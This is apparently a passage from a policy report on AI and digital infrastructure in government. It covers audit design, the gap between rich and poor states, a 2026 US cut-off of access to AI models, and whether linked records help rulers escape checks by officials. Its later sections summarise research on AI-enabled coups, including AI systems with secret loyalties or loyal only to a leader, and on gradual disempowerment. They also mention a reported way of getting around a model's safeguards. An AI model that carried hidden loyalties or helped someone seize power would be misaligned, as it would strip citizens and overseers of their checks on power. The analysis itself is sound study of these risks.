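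Only Australia, Chile, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland report all three controls. Australia and the Netherlands also had the best-documented scandals of the past decade, and they probably adopted some of the controls in response. If so, a strong set of safeguards partly reflects past harm. Countries with service agents may soon go through the same sequence of harm followed by controls, but faster. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an OECD working group of government officials warned that the abilities of these systems are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

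### The failures that nobody records

The cases in this section became public because someone could force their disclosure. Australia has Royal Commissions with the power to demand documents. Dutch members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions for years, and Indian petitioners got their Supreme Court to order a recount. Amnesty obtained files under Danish law, though they were redacted. None of the countries that launched service agents first has published an error rate, and the courts and the press in Albania and the United Arab Emirates are in a weaker position to ask for one.

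If one state has 20 serious failures and its auditors, courts and newspapers expose 80% of them, while another has 60 and exposes 10%, the public record will show 16 failures in the first state and 6 in the second. A list of scandals is therefore weak evidence of which states use AI most safely, or of how failures relate to infrastructure. Australia and the Netherlands have both good shared systems and strong inquiries, so they would have many recorded failures even if their systems were safer than average.

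Inspecting decisions without waiting for complaints would give a better comparison. An auditor could draw 1,000 automated decisions at random in each country, have officials decide them again from the original documents, and publish the share that were wrong and how many of the people affected had found out and got the mistake corrected. If the true error rate were 3%, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. Tax and benefit agencies in several countries already run similar checks on their ordinary payments, and a state with a working data exchange could pull the records in days.

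## Which states gain capacity as AI advances

Many governments lack the records or trained officials to run such an audit of automated decisions. In other words, they lack state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. AI could add to that capacity in tax collection, casework, inspection and planning. Strong states will pull further ahead if AI adds most where records are already good, but weak states will catch up if it adds most where clerks are scarce and files are on paper.

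### What AI could add

Tax authorities can use AI models to choose which returns to examine. Suppose an office can examine 10,000 returns a year and recovers 2,000 from each wrong one. If it picks returns at random and one in ten is wrong, it recovers 2 million. If it uses a model to pick them and three in ten are wrong, it recovers 6 million with the same staff.

An AI model that looks for tax evasion works best when it can compare a return with other records, such as the wages that employers report. In a study that audited about 40,000 Danish taxpayers, tax officials found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer declared. This also limits what AI can add in Denmark, because the records already prevent most evasion. States without such records have more unpaid tax to find, but their AI models would have less information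 to work from.

For casework, the United Nations Development Programme's press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) cites Singapore's Moments of Life service, which cut paperwork for new parents from about 120 minutes to 15. Much of that saving probably came from filling in forms with data that agencies already hold. Ordinary software can do this, so digital infrastructure raises state capacity with or without AI.

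Inspection depends on registries at a later stage. The French tax authority's model can spot an undeclared swimming pool from an aerial photograph, but the authority can't send a bill without knowing who owns the land. In a state without a reliable land registry, the same model would find pools but bring in no revenue.

Among government uses of AI, planning depends least on existing digital infrastructure. Bangkok's Traffy Fondue platform has handled nearly 600,000 residents' reports of city problems, and a city can sort such reports without connecting any registries. Similarly, Togo used satellite images to find its poorest districts without a social registry.

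The long-run effect depends on whether basic digital infrastructure is enough. If it is, as the order in which states launched service agents suggested, a state that builds it late can still get most of the benefit. If instead every improvement in a state's registries makes its AI more useful, the leaders will keep gaining more than everyone else.

### Is the gap widening?

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by their score on its GovTech Maturity Index, from group A (0.75 or more) to group D (below 0.25). Between 2022 and 2025, the gap between the average scores of groups A and D grew from 0.677 to 0.722, which the World Bank describes as a widening digital divide.

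The groups had different members in the two years, which weakens this comparison. Suppose group D consists of three countries scoring 0.05, 0.15 and 0.24, an average of 0.147. If the highest scorer improves to 0.27, it moves into group C, and the average of the remaining two is 0.10. Group D's average has fallen although no country got worse. The real group D shrank from about 30 economies to 28, so part of the fall in its average, from 0.159 to 0.140, may have happened this way.

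Scores by income group are better evidence, since countries seldom change group. High-income economies gained 0.027 on average, upper-middle-income economies 0.052 and lower-middle-income economies 0.024, while low-income economies lost 0.026. Upper-middle-income states are therefore catching up with high-income ones, but low-income states are falling behind.

Missing questionnaire answers may explain part of that loss. Of the 28 economies in group D, 16 did not fill in the World Bank's questionnaire, compared with 4 of the 80 in group A, and Bank staff can easily miss a system that nobody has described in public. Conflict probably explains more. The Bank classes 19 of the 28 as fragile or affected by conflict. Payroll and personnel systems suffered setbacks mostly in such countries, and a government that no longer knows whom it employs will gain little from giving its staff an AI assistant.

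The World Bank also reports that 157 of the 197 economies, or 80%, stayed in the same group, but this figure understates how much states are moving. Countries in the top group cannot move up, and each group covers about a quarter of the scale. The average score rose by 0.037 in three years, and at that rate a country would take about 20 years to cross a group. Of the roughly 130 economies below the top group in 2022, more than a fifth (29) moved up. Two low-income countries, Rwanda and Uganda, are now in the top group.

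The United Nations' e-government index (EGDI) gives a more hopeful picture. According to Xinhua, the world average rose by 4.6% between 2024 and 2026, from 0.6382 to 0.6675, while Africa's rose by 10.5%, Oceania's by 15.5% and that of the least developed countries by 16%. Africa's larger percentage gain partly reflects its low 2024 average of about 0.42, but it also gained more points than the world average, roughly 0.045 against 0.029, which narrowed the gap.

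The UN counts 1.95 billion people in countries below the world average, 53.3 million more than in 2024. They include about 87% of Africa's population. The total is a poor guide to the trend because the average moves and one large country can change the total sharply. India scored about 0.67 in 2024, almost exactly the 2026 average. If its score had fallen slightly by 2026, the count would have risen by more than 1.4 billion.

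The two indices cover different years and partly different groups of poor countries. The UN index also gives heavy weight to telecommunications and schooling, while the GTMI mostly covers the government's own systems. People in poor countries may therefore be getting better access to AI without their governments getting any better at using it.

UNDP expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In some rich economies two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. In a presentation of that work, Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, describes a "capability gap", in which rich governments gain more from AI. He also describes a "vulnerability gap", in which poor governments are more exposed to its harms because they lack registries that include their most vulnerable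 people and have to rely on foreign systems they cannot audit.

Schellekens also draws on the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found that new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. AI seems to fit this pattern so far, since nearly 70% of its 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, though many of those countries use it little. UNDP's evidence on government consists mainly of examples and readiness scores, so the divergence it describes is a forecast, and a plausible one for the poorest states.

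### Shared systems that late states can copy

A state that starts late does not have to write its own software. Finland and Iceland, for example, run Estonia's open-source X-Road. For identity, governments can use MOSIP, an open-source platform that a technology institute in Bangalore started in 2018. It includes the software to enrol people and issue ID numbers. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have adopted MOSIP, and all three are in the World Bank's second-highest group.

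India also promotes its systems abroad. During its G20 presidency in 2023, it proposed a global repository of digital public infrastructure and a fund to help poorer countries build it, and pledged an initial $25 million to the fund. It has signed agreements to share its platforms with more than a dozen countries, including Armenia, Sierra Leone and Papua New Guinea. Many of these agreements only promise cooperation, so the number signed is a poor measure of how many systems are running.

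Free software removes only part of the cost. A government that adopts MOSIP still has to send staff with fingerprint scanners to every district. At an illustrative $3 a person, India's entire $25 million would pay to enrol about 8 million people. The government also has to persuade its agencies to join a data exchange, which took Ukraine years even with Estonian help and popular services to offer.

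Lack of steady money may be the harder problem. The World Bank's *Bridging the gap in GovTech* calls unrealistic financing, often heavily reliant on foreign grants, a major obstacle to lasting reform. A donor may pay to launch an exchange layer and then leave the government to pay the engineers who keep it running. But officials from the 13 governments that Project Liberty Institute and Global Solutions Initiative studied consistently named fragmented mandates and weak coordination as the main barriers, and donors can't fix those from outside. Saudi Arabia had both money and leaders who could give orders, but few low-income states have either.

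### When a supplier's government cuts off access

Access to AI models may limit states more than their registries do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

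The government was reportedly worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July, 19 days after the order, that the department had since relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

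The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. If the department's reading stands, it could restrict other American models in the same way.

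The direct damage to governments seems to have been small, because the older models kept working and the controls lasted less than three weeks. A wider cut-off would do much more harm to an agency that relied on the technology. For example, a benefit office that gets 60,000 claims a year might have replaced its 24 clerks with an AI agent. During a 19-day cut-off, about 3,100 claims would arrive, and the office could not rehire and retrain its clerks in time to deal with them.

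If a benefits office lost access to its AI agent, the effect on families would depend on its other systems. If it had registries and coded rules, ordinary software could still work out who qualified and how much to pay, and parents would lose only the chat window. If the agent had been reading scanned payslips and interpreting the rules itself, the office would have no system left to do that work. A state that uses a model in place of infrastructure starts sooner but becomes more dependent on the model's supplier.

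### Good registries and foreign models

States with excellent registries can still depend on a small number of suppliers. The Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation (2025) declared their countries among the most digitally advanced in the world and pointed to their reliable, high-quality population registries. On 6 November 2026, ministers from the same region, including Estonia's, met in Copenhagen and adopted a statement about relying on too few suppliers (Teige, 2026, *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence*). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the statement covers critical digital infrastructure and services.

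Ukraine owns its registries, identity system and data exchange layer, Trembita, but Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini. According to an OECD entry, part of Diia.AI is on servers inside Diia's secure perimeter and part is in the cloud. If Ukraine lost access to Gemini, Trembita would keep working, so citizens could still order certificates from Diia's menu.

Ukraine is also building a national model. Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025) reports that the digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar are adapting Gemma, an open-weight Google model that anyone can download and run. They are collecting text from more than 90 government institutions, partly because existing models mistranslate legal documents and struggle with local mixtures of languages. They planned to train the model on Google's hardware abroad, then run it in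 Ukrainian data centres. Google can't switch off a copy that Ukraine has already downloaded, but Ukraine will need Google or another developer for the next generation of the model.

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American ones by some months. After the June order, some people in India urged the country to embrace Chinese and open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Ukraine rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for its national project.

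Estonia's justice and digital ministry advised the public in November 2026 not to use DeepSeek or Qwen, according to the Latvian news site nra.lv's *Tieslietu ministrija Igaunijā rekomendē izdzēst šīs trīs aplikācijas no telefona* (2026). The government had already barred its own agencies from using DeepSeek. Many of the ministry's objections to DeepSeek, such as the processing of data in China, apply to the company's own service, not to a copy running on an Estonian server. Its concern about censorship and influence applies to both, because a downloaded model keeps any slant from its training.

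A state with good digital infrastructure loses less accuracy when it replaces a foreign model with a weaker one it can run itself. Suppose the best foreign model gets each step of a benefit claim right 99% of the time, and the state's own model 97%. In the earlier example, if an agent does all eight steps, switching would cut the share of claims it gets right from 92% to 78%. If the infrastructure lets ordinary software do five of the steps, the share would fall only from 97% to 91%.

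Computing power limits a state's ability to train models much more than its ability to use them. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). But an office that handles 60,000 claims a year, with a model processing 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models work with) for each claim, would need an average of only about 190 tokens a second. One server with eight modern AI chips can probably handle many times that.

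The office would also need a steady power supply and staff who can keep the server running. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns that people who lack the data, computers and expertise may be unable to use a model even if it has an open licence. He adds that no AI system has yet met the formal standard for a digital public good, a label international bodies use to promote open software for development.

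| What the state uses | Examples | What a supplier or its government could do | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's servers | Gemini in Diia.AI | End access within hours | The state's own registries, rules and menus |
| Downloaded model | Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen | Withhold new versions, or the chips to run them | The current copy |
| Open-source infrastructure | X-Road, MOSIP | Stop providing updates and advice | The whole system, if local engineers can maintain it |

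### What each outcome means for relations between states

States can catch up in digital services while becoming dependent on foreign companies for AI. Ukraine, for example, has caught up with much richer countries but relies on Google for the model behind its agent.

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Likely effect on relations between states |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | AI keeps gaining from better records; conflict and short-lived grants hold back the poorest | Weak states rely more on aid and outside contractors, and negotiate with better-informed governments |
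| Catching up | A basic version of the layers is enough; open-source systems come with lasting funds; models read paper files well | More states can exchange records across borders; India and Estonia gain influence by setting standards and training officials |
| Dependence | Agencies replace staff or registries with models on foreign servers; few suppliers exist; governments restrict access | Suppliers' governments gain leverage; other states pool resources, build their own models or turn to a rival |

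Countries that export digital infrastructure gain a different kind of power from those that export AI models. India cannot switch off another country's copy of MOSIP, so its influence depends on other states continuing to want its help. The United States can quickly restrict access to a model on American servers, but each time it does, it gives other governments a reason to stop relying on American models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to reduce their dependence later.

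Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, makes a similar argument from experience as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. The distrust they caused outlasted the reforms that followed, and the EU's top court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the June order another step towards making such cut-offs normal.

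Governments had begun to look for alternatives before the order. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, so most European agencies could keep buying from American companies. One proposal in India would put 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year into domestic AI.

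Few states can afford that, and Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. Smaller states could share the cost. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an essay based on its 2025 report, suggests a shared cloud for South-East Asia and a joint South Asian effort to build models for local languages. Members would still depend on one another and on whichever country hosts the computers, but no single government could cut off everyone.

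A poor state acting alone can at least make it easy to change AI suppliers. Its benefit office could keep its records, rules and logs in its own systems and, every few months, run last year's claims through a second model from another country. If the results are nearly as good, the office can switch within days of losing access to the first model. An office whose only record of how it decides claims is its supplier's software would have to start again.

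## Who gains power inside a state

A government that keeps its own records, rules and logs can survive the loss of a foreign supplier, but whoever controls those systems can also use them to track critics or put pressure on a minority. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that such systems might increase. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory, for instance by taxing wages before workers receive them. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the government, such as jailing a critic or closing a newspaper.

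A state can have much of one and little of the other. A Chinese emperor could have a courtier executed, but he could not find out what a farmer in a distant province had earned. Denmark's tax authority knows almost everyone's wages, but the prime minister can't lock anyone up. Mann combined the two scales into four types of state:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
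| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as Western democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

State capacity is close to Mann's infrastructural power, so digital infrastructure and AI increase that power whenever they work as intended. Whether they also increase despotic power is less clear. Mann later called infrastructural power a two-way street, because the means a state uses to reach its citizens also help them make demands on it. For example, a tax record can prove someone's right to a pension.

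### The argument for concern

The argument that these systems do help despots runs as follows:

1. Rulers can do little alone. They need officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it.
2. Linked records let a small team do work that once took many offices. AI agents could take over the parts that need judgement, such as reading files and deciding whom to investigate.
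3. A ruler who needs fewer people to cooperate has fewer people to persuade.
4. The states best equipped to use AI in government may therefore be the easiest for a leader to capture.

Suppose an unlawful order needs *n* people to cooperate, and each has a chance *q* of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. The probability that nobody refuses or leaks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 2%, that probability is less than 2% for an order that needs 200 people and about 90% for one that needs five. Real officials don't act independently, since a leader can appoint loyal ones and one refusal may encourage others. But the number of people involved matters a great deal even when each is very likely to obey.

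*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three dangers: a leader could staff the government and army with AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that look neutral, and a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI did most of that work and generated most of the revenue, governments would need citizens less, and citizens could lose influence without anyone planning a coup.

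### Officials who refuse

South Korea was one of the world's most digital states in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon in April 2025, partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Yoon needed people to remove the lawmakers by force, which good digital registries could not do for him. This is strong evidence that officials can still stop a ruler, and some evidence against the idea that digital states are easy to capture.

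In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the commissioner of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in a safe. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions.

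In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could check names and addresses against tax records. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Other officials left too, but the sharing went ahead.

By law, an agency that wants a taxpayer's address must already have a name and address for that person, which is meant to prevent speculative searches. When ICE requested addresses, the IRS's procedure checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a US ZIP code. ICE requested information on 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied it for 47,000. *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’* (Hussein, 2026) reports a judge's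 finding that the IRS broke the law in about 42,695 of those cases. An official who read the requests one by one would probably have noticed that addresses were missing.

Linked records could weaken officials as a check in this way, although the procedure used ordinary software, not AI. Politics may also explain more of the change since 1972 than software does. The Treasury secretary backed Walters in 1972, but his successor in 2025 signed the agreement himself.

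### Merging American databases

The tax case was part of a wider effort to join up federal records. In March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025), which told agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and to remove guidance that hindered sharing. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and overpayments, which is one of the main reasons governments link records. In a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Venzke (2025) accepted that sharing can bring benefits but warned of surveillance, misuse and security breaches.

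Much of the work fell to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation that Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk led at first. At the Office of Personnel Management, about twenty DOGE staff gained access to systems with records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal workers. The government said they were modernising the office. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the office had broken privacy law, and that earlier modernisation work had not needed such access. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) notes that by then many of the DOGE staff had left and the office had withdrawn their access. Trujillo's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, represented the workers.

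The government's admissions about the Social Security Administration are the most serious evidence of misuse. A DOGE employee signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that DOGE staff also used an unauthorised server, and that the agency still didn't know everything they had accessed or shared. Two of them gained access after a judge had ordered the agency to stop it.

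Despite these admissions, a federal appeals court in April 2026 lifted the court order that limited DOGE's access. It ruled on the record as it stood when the lower court acted. One judge, Julius Richardson, reasoned that general access to a vast database differs from targeted snooping, so the people in it had suffered no concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). On that view, people could sue only after someone had looked them up, which they might never discover.

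Courts did limit all four of these projects at some point, but only after the sharing had begun:

| Records | Sharing began | First court limit | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal workers' files | January 2025 | February 2025 | Ruled unlawful, remedy undecided |
| Social Security data | Early 2025 | March 2025 | Limits lifted, case continues |
| Taxpayers' addresses | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | Appeals court upheld the block |
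| Citizenship checks on voters | May 2025 | June 2026 | Running while the appeal continues |

A team can copy a database in hours, so even a month's delay can be too long. The federal workers have asked Judge Cote to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted, but proving that every copy is gone may be impossible.

The checks on voters use SAVE, a system DHS has long used to confirm the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. In 2025 it began to include Social Security records and to let states search for many people at once. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which searches its files and sends the result to DHS. The state then learns whether SAVE has confirmed the person as a citizen. If it hasn't, the state must ask the voter for proof.

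DHS (2026) told the Supreme Court that SAVE receives more than a million requests a day, including some about benefits. If each request took a clerk ten minutes, handling them would require about 21,000 full-time clerks. Replacing clerks on that scale doesn't require AI once the records are linked.

SAVE was fast, but some of the records it used were wrong. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters it flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). A Louisiana voter had become a citizen, but her Social Security record didn't show it.

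A district judge ruled in June 2026 that the expansion broke privacy law. In September the Supreme Court let the system run during the appeal, and the majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) reasoned that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy rules. Exceptions in other laws, even decades-old ones, can therefore weaken the legal barriers between databases.

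These cases show that a government can gather records quickly over the objections of its own officials. They are weaker evidence about capture, because the United States has neither a national digital identity nor a general data exchange layer. The lack of this infrastructure did not prevent the mergers, but it forced DOGE to gain access agency by agency, which gave officials and courts several chances to object.

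### AI and political control in China

Evidence that AI itself helps rulers comes mainly from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched reports of local unrest with government purchasing records. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI. To test whether it worked, the economists looked at weather that normally brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, including products for private customers.

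Linked police records seem to have had a similar effect before modern AI. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on public goods fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

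Both studies compare places within one country, so national wealth and leadership can't explain the results. But Beraja and colleagues rely on media reports of unrest, and places with better surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Facial recognition also still needs police to make arrests. Most importantly, China already had strong despotic power in Mann's sense, so the studies don't show that AI can turn a democracy into an autocracy. They are good evidence that it can help rulers who face no elections stay in control.

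*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) extends the finding beyond China. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial-recognition AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. The United Arab Emirates is putting public data and AI under one national authority. Governments like this one have no elected government to capture, so the risk is likewise that AI entrenches the existing rulers.

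### Would AI agents obey?

No government is known to have used AI agents to bypass officials who refused an unlawful order, so this part of the argument is a forecast. Today's service agents issue certificates and renew licences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a reasonable assumption for the next few years, given how fast AI models are improving. Governments' use of AI models is less predictable, since even Ukraine's agent took a year to cover four kinds of document.

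The forecast also depends on whether agents would obey orders. In the earlier example, 200 officials each had a 2% chance of refusing. If 200 copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies' decisions would be strongly correlated, and they might all obey or all refuse. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a stronger check than the officials it replaced, because a leader could not get around one copy's refusal by asking another.

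Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. They also recommend that outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or office control access to the most capable models.

However, the government may be able to choose a model that doesn't refuse. In its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic acted much like a commissioner who won't sign, and the government looked for another supplier. A state that runs a downloaded model doesn't need another supplier, because its engineers can retrain the model until it complies. Independence from foreign suppliers protects a state against sudden cut-offs, but it also removes one outside check on its rulers.

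### Central store, decentralised exchange or no exchange

Defenders of digital infrastructure reply that the danger depends on its design. In a central data store, one operator keeps copies of many agencies' records. In a decentralised exchange such as X-Road, each agency keeps its own records and answers requests for them. A state with no exchange shares records through letters, phone calls and occasional bulk copies.

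| | Central data store | Decentralised exchange | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a leader needs to search everyone's records | Control of one operator | Cooperation or control of each agency | Separate copies from each agency, then software to match them |
| Who can refuse | The operator's staff | The head and engineers of each agency | Officials at each agency, and clerks who handle requests |
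| Trace left behind | One log, which the operator controls | Signed logs at both agencies | Letters, emails or nothing |
| What an intruder can reach | Potentially all the records | Usually one agency's records | Usually one agency's records |
| Use for service agents | Easy | Easy, once each agency grants permission | Hard |

The American government already has some central systems, including the Treasury's, through which most federal bodies make their payments. In early 2025 one employee on the Treasury's DOGE team had access to three of those payment systems, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). In a decentralised system, that employee would have had to approach many agencies for similar access.

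A decentralised design still leaves two gaps. The first is that an exchange controls only the requests that pass through it, so a leader's team with an administrator's password for a registry could copy the records without leaving an entry in the exchange's logs. DOGE staff had this kind of direct access to agencies' systems. The second is that requests can be made in bulk. In the voter checks, the Social Security Administration keeps its own files and answers queries, as an agency on X-Road would, but states can submit their whole voter lists for checking.

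Technical limits could narrow the second gap. A benefit agency with 60,000 claims a year needs to look up about 240 families each working day. The exchange could reject any request that doesn't cite an open claim, and warn an outside auditor if the agency suddenly asked for a million records. If the IRS had published its postcode check as machine-readable law, the taxpayers' lawyers could have found the mismatch with the statute before ICE received anything. A leader can order such limits removed, but people can see that decision and challenge it.

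Citizens' access to logs helps in the same way, provided that the logs are complete and the ruler can't edit them. X-Road keeps signed, time-stamped logs at both ends, so one agency can't easily hide a request that the other recorded. If the same minister controls both agencies, a court or parliament's auditor needs a copy too. Estonia's data tracker would show a journalist that the police had looked up her address, but she would still need a judge willing to hear her complaint.

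Chatham House, a London policy institute that favours digital public infrastructure, also wants governance to prevent new concentrations of power. It suggests a system like one from India in which people consent to each specific use of their data. Consent works well when a citizen asks an agent to fetch a credit report, but it offers little protection against police or tax officials, because the law usually lets them access the data without consent.

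Split authority also protects people from central power only when some of the separate governments disagree with the central one. In 2025 the US agriculture department demanded the states' records on food aid recipients. More than twenty states sued, and a federal judge stopped the department from withholding money from them for refusing. But several states supported the federal voter checks. EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Trump-Vance Administration’s Bid to Pause Ruling* (2026) reports that Florida and others had sued DHS over SAVE and won a settlement that required it to keep the bulk searches. EPIC, a privacy group, is among those suing to end them.

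Without a data exchange, a ruler has to go through the most people, but this is not necessarily the safest arrangement, because officials who can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. In the American South before 1965, local registrars used their discretion to keep Black citizens off the voter rolls, and federal officials and courts had to stop them. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials took workers' wages until fingerprint cards made that harder. Kenyans who can't use the government's website have to give their personal data to a cyber café attendant.

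Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people are free only where the state is strong enough to protect them from violence and from domination by neighbours, bosses or warlords, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A state too weak to inspect employers or enforce court judgments cannot protect its citizens from those who hold private power over them.

By this argument, a decentralised exchange is the best of the three designs, because it lets a state pay people correctly while leaving many agencies able to object. But whoever governs in 2040 will inherit the connections a state builds between its registries in 2027. Independent auditors, courts that can act within days and legal protection for officials who refuse are therefore best set up before the registries are connected, while the government still needs parliament's approval and the agencies'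 cooperation to connect them.
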